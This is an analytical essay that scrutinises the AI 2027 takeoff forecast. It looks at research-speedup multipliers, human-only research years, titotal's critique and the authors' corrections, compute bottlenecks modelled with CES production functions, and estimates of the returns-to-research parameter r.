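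Changing any one multiplier doesn't affect the length of takeoff very much if the others stay the same. Even if the most speculative one, the 2,000, were eight times too high, takeoff would lengthen by less than three months, because that multiplier applies only at the very end. The "moderately lower" row uses 3 for the SC and 18 for the SAR, the middle of the range that the polls and interviews support, and scales down the two higher multipliers in proportion. In the "all four low" row, the best researcher's taste is also only twice the median researcher's, which reduces the gains above the SAR, and takeoff lasts about three years. The forecast would then be substantially wrong, but the transition would still be very fast by most standards.

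In the last two rows, the multiplier stops rising. If AI matched the best human researchers but never developed better research taste, the remaining work would take humans alone 114 years, and the speedup would stay at 25. So the one-year takeoff forecast depends more on AI continuing to improve beyond the human range than on the exact value of 25 or 250. The 5.0 and 23.6 years are also too long as predictions, because the formula assumes a company buys no more chips, when it would buy many over such a period.

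The length of takeoff also depends on how the multiplier changes between milestones. With the original four numbers, takeoff would last 1.9 years if the multiplier stayed at each milestone's value until the next one arrived, as it might if the company were slow to put each improvement to use. It would last 0.63 years if the multiplier rose by equal amounts for each human-only year of progress. The forecast uses an exponential path, which gives a length between these two, but doesn't explain why that path is the right one.

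### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland had small surveys to help them set the multipliers, but none for the human-only years. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about those years. Kokotajlo had some ideas about the first stretch, and Lifland extrapolated from them to the later ones.

The 4 years from SC to SAR combine four possibilities. Besides the 15% chance that no time is needed, the takeoff forecast gives a 25% chance that the coder only lacks practice at research tasks, and that training it on them takes no more compute than training the coder did. People would then mainly have to build new training environments, such as ones where AI tries to replicate a paper or predict an experiment's result, which might take 2 years. The forecast also gives a 30% chance that this training needs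 much more compute, so that people would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, such as a need to learn from much less data. Its guess for each of the last two cases is about 5 years.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast suggests that a scientific obstacle would take years but not decades to overcome, citing the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later system that learns from far less experience. It also argues that most obstacles serious enough to rule out an SAR in 2027 would have ruled out an SC in 2027 as well. That second argument supports a short gap between SC and SAR only for readers who accept the 2027 date for SC. If the 4-year estimate should be 8 years, takeoff lasts 0.4 years longer.

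The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a formula. It assumes that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher took the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. Lifland then guesses that people would need 5 more years to get from there to an SAR. The total research done would therefore grow from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

By definition, an SIAR is twice as far above an SAR as an SAR is above the median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. Lifland assumes that each doubling of the total research makes AI better by the same factor. Going twice as far thus means multiplying the total by 1.5 twice:

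15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75.

The forecast accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the first 5 years of work improve AI by a certain factor, improving it by the square of that factor takes almost four times as long.

The same rule applies to the last stretch, from SIAR to ASI. Lifland puts this distance at 1.5 times the distance from SAR to SIAR, including an allowance for further diminishing returns. Total research at SIAR is 33.75 years, and it has to grow to 1.5³ times that, which takes another 80 years of research. The simulation's median is 95 because it draws the inputs from wide distributions rather than using only their midpoints.

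The results are therefore very sensitive to the guess of 5 years, which has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The table below shows the later stretches recalculated for other values, using the original multipliers and keeping the first stretch at 4 human-only years.

| Human-only years from median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Takeoff in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
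| 2.5 | 7 | 19 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 37 |

Doubling the 5 lengthens takeoff more than halving all four multipliers does. If people need longer to get from a median researcher to an SAR, they probably also need longer to get from an SC to an SAR, since the two periods overlap. Doubling both estimates gives a takeoff of 2.7 years. A lower estimate than 5 shortens takeoff by only a few months, so uncertainty about this number makes a slow takeoff much more likely than it looks from the median.

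The figure of 10 years for earlier research is also a quick estimate. If the right figure were 5, 5 more years would double the total instead of increasing it by half, and takeoff would last 1.3 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the 10-year case as an example in their text and give little reason to prefer 5 years to 10.

### The slower outside forecasts

The authors also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, compared with the authors' 0.3. Three also forecast the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming the SAR arrived in 2027. Their median was one year, again compared with the authors' 0.3.

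For that second step, the FutureSearch forecasters expected less work than the authors did, with a median of 11.5 human-only years instead of 19. With the authors' multipliers, 11.5 years of work would take about two months. But the forecasters expected the step to take a full year, which implies an average speedup of only about 12, less than half of the 25 that the authors expect at the start of the step. Dividing one median by another is crude, and the forecasters may have been allowing for delays that the formula leaves out. Still, they evidently doubted that AI would speed up research as much as the authors expected. They also gave less weight to very slow outcomes, with 27 human-only years at the upper end of their 80% range instead of 380.

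Three or four forecasters are too few to settle the matter, but their numbers show why the length of a takeoff forecast isn't enough to judge it by. A forecast can be short despite a low multiplier if it assumes that little work remains.

### titotal's critique of the earlier speedups

The best-known criticism of the project's mathematics, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examines only the timelines forecast, which estimates when the SC will arrive, not the takeoff forecast. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published it in June 2025. Much of it concerns how the timelines forecast extrapolates the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The part relevant to multipliers is about the speedups AI provides before it reaches the SC level.

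Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separated existing AI from an SC. They then shortened that time by assuming that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Their multiplier started at about 1.1 and rose exponentially until the SC was reached. Lifland's median for the multiplier at that point was 8.5, compared with 5 in the takeoff forecast.

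titotal ran this curve backward. If it describes how AI speeds up research, it should also give sensible values for the recent past, but for 2022 it gives about 0.6. A multiplier below 1 would mean that AI was slowing research down. The curve also implies that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. For the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier at the SC would have to be just 1.17.

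Though unrealistic as an estimate of what an SC could do, the 1.17 shows that a multiplier can't have grown at one steady percentage rate from almost nothing in 2022 to 8.5 at the SC, so the curve must have the wrong shape. The shape mattered because the early speedups had a large effect on the forecast. According to titotal, removing them from the more complex of the forecast's two models delayed Lifland's median date for the SC by four years.

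In his first reply, written for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland hardly addressed this point. He said they hadn't been able to study the section on speedups closely, that it mostly concerned an older version of the model, and that the overall effect seemed intuitively reasonable. He conceded several other mistakes and offered a $500 bounty, but maintained that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility.

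### What the authors conceded later

The fuller reply came several months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It attributed the strange values for the past to a bug. Lifland had meant the *gain* from AI to grow exponentially, not the multiplier itself. A multiplier of 1.1 is a gain of 0.1, and one of 8.5 is a gain of 7.5. Halfway to the SC, the multiplier should therefore have been

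1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87,

but the code calculated √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median date for the SC back by about nine months.

The intended curve can't fall below 1, however far back it goes. The AI Futures Project compared it with what six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated earlier models had done to speed up research, and found a reasonable match. This answers titotal's objection about the past, but it doesn't validate the forecast. The six estimates are opinions, since nobody measured the speedups at the time, and a curve that fits multipliers close to 1 could still be wrong about when the multiplier will reach 8.5.

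Peter Johnson, who had also gone through the code, raised the related problem that in the version of the model where progress accelerates by itself, the predicted date barely depends on what AI can do today. In that version, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months if the first takes 4.5 months. Johnson argued that this assumption and the research speedups together almost determined the result. When titotal made the same objection, the AI Futures Project replied that someone who assumes a lower starting ability should also assume a slower first doubling. That is a reasonable way to use the model, but the original code didn't make that adjustment.

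Johnson also received $500. Addressing all the problems that he and titotal had found, along with a few smaller ones the authors themselves had noticed, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model went further, moving the SC date from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters. The project attributes the five-year delay roughly as follows.

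| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research automation before the SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth in task length | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute, and not only labor, as an input to research | 1 year |

The five-year figure comes from comparing the versions in which task length grows faster than exponentially. The delay is three and a quarter years when measured from the old model's exponential version, which predicted September 2028.

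The largest item has two causes. First, the old model gave AI too high a multiplier on the way to the SC. The bug caused only half of that excess, and the rest came from an interpolation method that was too optimistic even when it worked as intended. Second, the model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. titotal's critique didn't identify this omission, and the authors say they hadn't noticed it.

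titotal was therefore right that the early speedups were too large, although the authors' later corrections went well beyond the one error they credit directly to the critique. The two sides still disagree about whether such models deserve any weight in people's decisions. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical or empirical support first, while the AI Futures Project answers that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone. The size of the revisions favors titotal's caution about precise dates. But the revisions were possible only because the authors had published equations and code that other people could check.

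### Whether the takeoff forecast has the same faults

The interpolation bug would make almost no difference to takeoff, because subtracting 1 from the multiplier matters a great deal when it is 1.1 but very little when it is 5 or more. Recalculating the three stretches with the gain (the multiplier minus 1) growing exponentially, instead of the multiplier itself, adds about four days.

The growing difficulty of research could matter much more. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast avoids the timelines model's mistake because it compares "like to like". He said the human-only years already include this difficulty, and the multiplier compares AI with people at the same stage.

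A simple example supports him. Suppose researchers have done 10 years of work so far, and each doubling of that total improves AI by one step. At a constant pace, people would need 10, 20 and 40 years for the next three steps. An AI that is always ten times as fast would need 1, 2 and 4 years, or 7 in total. The takeoff method adds up the 70 human-only years and divides by 10, which gives the same answer. The timelines model in effect assumed that every step would take the same amount of work, so it would have counted 30 years of human work and predicted 3. This mistake is easy to overlook because growing staffs and computing budgets have kept progress steady despite the increasing difficulty.

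So the division itself is sound, and no correction like the one to the timelines model is needed. But the forecast is then only as good as its human-only years, and a mistake about how fast research gets harder would enter there. For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for the growing difficulty only by intuition. For the later steps they used the doubling rule, although they acknowledge that the return on each doubling should fall as AI approaches the limits of what software can achieve. (The AI Futures Project's newer takeoff model treats this difficulty differently and has a slower median takeoff.)

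There is also a mismatch in staffing, because the human-only years assume a fixed staff, while the definition of the multiplier compares AI with a staff that keeps growing as it has in the past. The difference is small over one year but would be large over five or ten. Once the hypothetical human staff had doubled, the same AI would have a lower multiplier, and dividing the original human-only years by it would make takeoff look too slow.

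At the highest levels, comparing AI progress with human-only progress may stop making sense. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI will eventually make discoveries that people never could, which would make the multiplier infinite. But the human-only years would then be infinite too, and dividing one by the other gives no date. The upper end of their range for the last stretch, a million human-only years, is already close to this problem. Estimating two enormous numbers separately is a poor way to work out how long the AI itself would take, which is what matters for the date.

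The multipliers come from people's experience of research today, so they apply to later stages only if AI can speed up the remaining work by as much. If good ideas become scarce because testing each one requires a longer or larger experiment, people would need more years, and the forecast would divide those extra years by several hundred, even though an AI can't shorten an experiment by thinking faster. If 1% of the 95 human-only years before ASI were unavoidable waiting, that waiting would add more than 11 months, which is longer than the entire takeoff in the median calculation.

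## Testing whether experiment compute caps the speedup

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the takeoff forecast assumes that the company gets no more chips. Extra AI labor might therefore stop helping at some point, however many agents the company runs and however clever they are. If the pace of research could never rise more than fivefold with the same chips, the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 would all be impossible.

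How high any such cap is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Estimates based on AI companies' spending range from very well to not at all, depending on how one counts experiments. On most views, the 5x multiplier for a superhuman coder is at most a little too high. The 25x multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher requires either optimistic assumptions about compute or research taste good enough to get much more out of each experiment.

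### The formula behind the objection

Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), sets out the objection before arguing against it. Machine learning is empirical, so researchers can't work out in advance what will succeed. Careful work saves some compute, but once every experiment is as efficient as it can be, more researchers add nothing. Good ideas also become scarcer, so each one takes more experiments to find, and on a fixed supply of chips progress eventually slows.

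Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, and all three start at 1. The weight *a* is the percentage by which 1% more compute raises Y at that starting point. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and is easier to interpret as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

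When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With K fixed at 1, output can never exceed a^(1/ρ). If compute and labor have equal weight (a = 0.5), the cap is 2 when σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 when σ is 0.8 (ρ = −0.25). If σ is 1 or more, there is no cap.

The table shows the pace of research for different amounts of labor. The superhuman coder's estimated speedup in coding is about 100 times, and 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast would provide 900 times the labor.

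| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 16 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | No cap |

Values of σ from 0.7 to 1 give nearly the same speedup with ten times the labor, but with 900 times the labor they give speedups ranging from 4.5 to 30. Modest speedups from today's AI therefore can't be used to tell whether a cap exists or how high it is.

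Compute still matters even without a cap. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, and the result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts that weight at about two thirds, based on a guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending. Output then grows only with the cube root of labor. A 25-fold speedup would take about 15,600 (25³) times as much labor, compared with 625 (25²) times if labor and compute had equal weights.

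Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use this formula, but one of their estimates for the superhuman AI researcher implies a value of σ. In their calculation from polls about working with less compute, every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion. This is exactly what happens when σ is 1, so the estimate assumes that compute doesn't cap the speedup. Their figure of 0.4 for a tenfold cut corresponds to a compute weight of 0.4.

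### Epoch AI's case for a low cap

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a shortage of compute would probably stop a software-only acceleration early. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. They wrote that a value this low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 caps the research speedup at 5x.

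Erdil and Barnett also point out that, of the software fields with data, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in algorithms, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's earlier post *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests this may be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. This pattern is good evidence that compute helps research. But as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, it can't show how far labor could replace compute, because companies were increasing both at once.

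Their third argument is that software libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, have already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. This is weak evidence for a cap, because a modest increase in labor would have had a modest effect at any of the higher values of σ in the table. Erdil and Barnett consider all of this evidence poor. They can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but they think a software-only acceleration should count as unlikely until someone shows otherwise.

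Small experiments may not lead researchers to the best ideas. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work at the University of Chicago's XLab which found, roughly, that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It improves performance greatly when training compute is plentiful but much less when compute is scarce. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have passed it over.

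If many important ideas are like this, a company can't make up for a shortage of chips just by running smaller experiments. Past rates of software progress would also be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware, because some of the gains credited to better software would have depended on growth in compute.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

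In the first version of the analysis, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. This put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor replaces compute easily, and compute does not cap the speedup.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, a company that doubles both its research compute and the compute used for its training runs can't run any more useful experiments than before. Models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated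 σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

The sign of the effect thus depends on how an experiment is defined, and neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although that input is supposed to vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the second version's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not reassuring.

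Their other data has flaws too. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of chips and people, which is doubtful in an industry growing so quickly and short of both.

Whitfill and Wu ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimates do stay around or below zero. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Only an estimate below 1 implies a cap on the speedup, so the new value implies one where the original did not, although its margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, the cap would be about 325, which is above the multiplier of 250 but below the 2,000.

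A σ of zero is hard to believe for today's companies. It would mean that AI couldn't speed up research without more experiments, and that companies had no reason to compete for researchers. Davidson makes a similar point, taking very high salaries as a sign that extra talent is still valuable and researchers' requests for more compute as a sign that compute is valuable too. One commenter replied that companies may also pay for famous names to impress investors. That could explain part of the salaries, but probably not all.

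Work published in 2026 has mostly clarified the question without answering it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments from compute for running AI researchers, and describes how a shortage of either could weaken the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model and lists it as a subject for future research. METR has applied the CES formula to a different pair of inputs, coding and all other research work, and tried a range of values because nobody knows which is right.

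*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. This would be a more direct test because it avoids inferring σ from prices. The paper also proposes checking how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the largest scale would take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

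### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute could limit progress but thinks estimates from other industries exaggerate the problem. Those estimates imply a maximum speedup of anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times. Most come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. AI could increase research labor a thousandfold or more, and a formula fitted to those data may not hold for so large a change.

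Most of these estimates also measure short-run effects. If a factory suddenly doubles its workers without adding machines, the workers get in each other's way. Given time, the owner can reorganize production around the larger staff, which may be why long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson suggests fast AIs could reorganize their research in days or weeks. That speed is plausible for planning and writing code, but the AIs would still have to run experiments to find out whether the new way of working was better.

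Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so the scarce input is no longer fixed, contrary to the objection. But this helps only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If they have to experiment near the frontier, the number of experiments they can run doesn't change, because the frontier model improves along with the smaller ones.

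Davidson argues against the near-frontier version using the past ten years as evidence. He believes training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A commenter replied that a company whose models become a hundred times more expensive can still run hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of their scale if its research budget grows too. Davidson said he wasn't confident about the trend. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio, so their data can't settle whether the number fell.

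Another commenter argued that past growth in compute and labor is evidence against the simple version of the formula. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while the labor devoted to frontier research grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have been nearly worthless at some point, either the labor when compute was scarce or the compute once it was abundant. Davidson found this persuasive and became more confident that any cap is above 30. But he thought it was weaker evidence against the near-frontier version, in which the number of experiments has changed much less.

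His most direct argument is that the caps from other industries are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up today's research at least 10-fold, and somewhat hard to believe that they couldn't speed it up 30-fold. His view is not independent support for the multipliers, because his reasons partly overlap with the takeoff forecast's lists of factors and he refers readers to that then-forthcoming forecast.

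Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With equal weights, that means the speedup has a cap of at least 32, or possibly no cap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, which he co-wrote, assumed a ρ of 0, but he now thinks that is probably a little too high. Although he is a leading critic of the compute objection, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

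### Research that needs fewer chips

A company could also change what it works on. The CES formula treats all research as one activity with one σ, but training a frontier model takes more compute than writing better tools for an AI agent. Davidson expects companies to move toward whatever makes the best use of abundant labor, and argues that compute stops progress only if it limits every route to better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several routes, including predicting large-scale results from small experiments and making algorithmic progress that needs no experiments at all.

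The takeoff forecast's multiplier of 5 already includes this shift, through a factor of 1.2 to 2 for smaller experiments. But Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that some research loses most of its value when its experiments shrink, and the factor doesn't show how much progress a company could make with only the kinds of research that need less compute.

The AI Futures Project's newer model doesn't include this shift in research direction. Lifland gave the omission as one reason for putting the chance that AI goes from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, above the model's 26%. The adjustment is small and also reflects automation in chip production and the wider economy, which suggests that he doesn't expect the shift to remove the bottleneck.

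### Whether better taste raises the cap

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that without better experiment selection, a shortage of chips and the time experiments take to run would soon produce steeply diminishing returns. The higher multipliers depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that if coding were instant but research taste stayed at today's level, the company would still have the same chips and would be no better at deciding how to use them. He recalled that in the newer model, unlimited coding labor would give software research "15x uplift or something". In the simple formula with equal weights, a 15x cap corresponds to a σ of about 0.8.

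Taste works differently in that model because it multiplies the value of experiment compute. A company with five times better taste gets five times as much from every hour of computing. In the formula, taste (*T*) then belongs with compute:

Y = (a(TK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With unlimited labor, the cap is now *T* times as high. If unlimited coding gives a multiplier of 15, reaching 250 requires taste about 17 times better than today's, and reaching 2,000 requires taste about 130 times better. A cap on the speedup from coding therefore doesn't rule out the higher multipliers.

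Epoch AI's version of the objection counts smarter researchers as more labor, so they can't get past the limit set by compute. If σ is 0.7, even perfect researchers can't exceed a speedup of 5 on today's chips. Davidson also counts intelligence as labor, but he sees this as a reason to expect a higher σ. Much of the disagreement about compute is therefore about whether better judgment adds to researchers' labor or to the value of their experiments.

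The best model's 2.3-fold saving in compute on *TasteVal* partly supports the second view, because better choices substituted for chips. But the multiplier of 250 requires a much larger saving in a leading company's work, and better taste would not reduce the compute needed for an experiment that has to be large.

Waiting for results also limits the speedup, because even a company with plenty of chips must sometimes see one result before it can choose the next experiment. In the comments under his post, Davidson sketched a formula in which returns to research fall so steeply for this reason that even a tenfold speedup is hard to reach. He doubted the formula, partly because it would imply that expanding research in other sciences eventually becomes pointless, which hasn't happened. He still expected such waiting to slow progress somewhat, and neither a higher σ nor more chips would remove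 it.

### What the views imply for the 5 and the 25

The superhuman coder makes coding labor about 100 times as productive. With equal weights on labor and compute, the manufacturing value of σ, 0.7, gives a speedup of 3.7. A cap of 15 on the speedup gives 5.3, almost exactly the takeoff forecast's number, and Davidson's range gives 6 to 10. These figures are generous because they treat all research labor as coding. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the cap of 15 gives only 3.4, and even a σ of 1 gives 4.6. A multiplier of 3 to 5 is therefore compatible with every view except the near-frontier one, in which labor adds almost nothing.

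The answer for the superhuman AI researcher depends much more on assumptions. The next table shows the speedup from 900 times as much labor for three compute weights. The weight of 0.4 comes from the takeoff forecast's polls, 0.5 is Davidson's assumption, and 0.67 is the estimate based on research spending.

| σ | Compute weight 0.4 | Compute weight 0.5 | Compute weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
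| 0.8 | 15 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 59 | 30 | 9.7 |

The takeoff forecast's poll-based estimate in effect starts from the 59. Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust for duplicated work, shared blind spots and talent, which roughly halves the number and brings it close to 25. Similar adjustments would leave every other entry in the table at about 15 or less. So unless taste contributes more, reaching 25 requires both the highest σ and the lowest compute weight in the table.

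AI 2027's view of research taste suggests another way to reach that speedup. If unlimited coding labor gives a speedup of 15, then 900 times as much coding labor gives about 8, and taste has to supply a further factor of about 3. That is close to the gap of 3.25 between median and top researchers in AI 2027's survey. But today's staff are not all at the median, so replacing them with copies of the best researcher would gain less than 3.25. The rest would have to come from giving each decision far more thought than people have time for, which is possible, but its effect is unmeasured.

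## Testing whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Better research taste could let a company overcome a shortage of chips, but improving an AI's taste takes research, and each improvement takes more research than the last. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. The parameter r compares these two rates and is above 1 when AI improves faster.

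Published estimates of r range from about 0.3 to 4. The takeoff forecast's numbers imply an r of about 2. The same forecasters' newer model has a median equivalent to about 0.8, so their median case no longer includes the acceleration behind the one-year takeoff, though it remains a substantial possibility.

### What r measures

The parameter r is the number of times AI's research ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort means all the research done so far, measured in years of work by a fixed human staff. Ability means how many times faster AI makes research. If each doubling of effort quadruples ability, r is 2.

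Suppose researchers have done 10 years of work, and AI now makes research 10 times as fast as people alone. The next 10 years' worth of work, which doubles the total, takes one year. The doubling after that requires 20 years' worth. If r is 2, AI is by then four times as fast as before, and the 20 years take six months. If r is 1, AI is only twice as fast, and they take another full year. If r is 0.5, they take 1.4 years, and the doubling after that takes two. (This ignores improvement within each period.)

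The same relationship holds for the research speedup multiplier. Each doubling of the multiplier takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

*b* = 2^(1/r − 1).

An *r* of 2 gives a *b* of 0.71, and an *r* of 0.5 gives a *b* of 2. An *r* slightly above 1 produces only mild acceleration. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last.

### The forecast's r is closer to 2 than to 4

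Kokotajlo and Lifland put their median r at about 4. They calculate it from the step between an AI as good as the company's median researcher and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). That step takes total research from 10 years to 15, which is 0.58 doublings of effort. They estimate that it makes research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings of ability, and 2.3 divided by 0.58 is about 4. If the step took 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3.

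The multipliers they adopted imply a lower r. Between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), total research grows from 15 years to 34, or 1.2 doublings, while the multiplier rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. That makes r about 2.8. Between the SIAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI), total research grows from 34 years to 129 and the multiplier rises eightfold, so r is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later gave almost the same values, 2.77 and 1.56. Most of the gap between 4 and 2.8 comes from the survey of researchers, because the higher multipliers use the survey's 3.25-fold difference in taste alone instead of a fivefold difference in overall research speed.

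The project now summarizes the whole forecast with a *b* of 0.7, which corresponds to an r of 2.1. Tom Davidson's best guess for r in 2022 was 2, so the forecast was less of an outlier than its stated r of 4 suggests. It looks aggressive beside Davidson's current work mainly because he has since lowered his estimate to 1.2.

### How Davidson reached 1.2

The 1.2 comes from Forethought's 2025 model, by Davidson and Houlden, which extends an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson on whether automated research would accelerate itself. They start from an Epoch AI estimate that in computer vision, the field of AI that deals with images, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments. For each one, the last column of the table shows what r would be if only that adjustment were left out.

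| Adjustment | r after the adjustment | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | – |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning, better tools and prompting add further gains | 4 | 0.8 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | 1.6 |
| No new scales of hardware, each with its own easy improvements | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 | 1.7 |

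Without either of the two upward adjustments, r would be below 1. Both are based largely on judgment, as are most of the downward ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

Even when progress accelerates in their model, the acceleration doesn't last. They assume that r falls steadily as software approaches the most efficient AI that could exist, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that fully automates research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, or after roughly a 70-fold gain in efficiency if the limit is at the middle of their range. Progress then slows, although it is still much faster than today.

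These assumptions give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce ten. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation also gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the original forecast's median.

### Whether to count new capabilities

Kokotajlo and Lifland most dispute the largest adjustment in the table, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8. The usual measure of software progress is how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measuring "down". Measuring "up" means estimating how much more compute the older algorithms would need to match today's best model. The second number could be far larger, because old methods may scale badly to new abilities or never reach them.

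In their chess example, Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best programs, so no amount of extra human effort equals the programs' advantage. They conclude that doubling r is not enough to account for new capabilities.

Forethought estimates the adjustment by asking how many more copies of a model would be as useful as training the model with twice the effective compute. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, which makes doubling effective compute as useful as running four times as many copies. For this adjustment alone to raise their final r from 1.2 to the forecast's 2.1, doubling effective compute would have to be as useful as running about 11 times as many copies.

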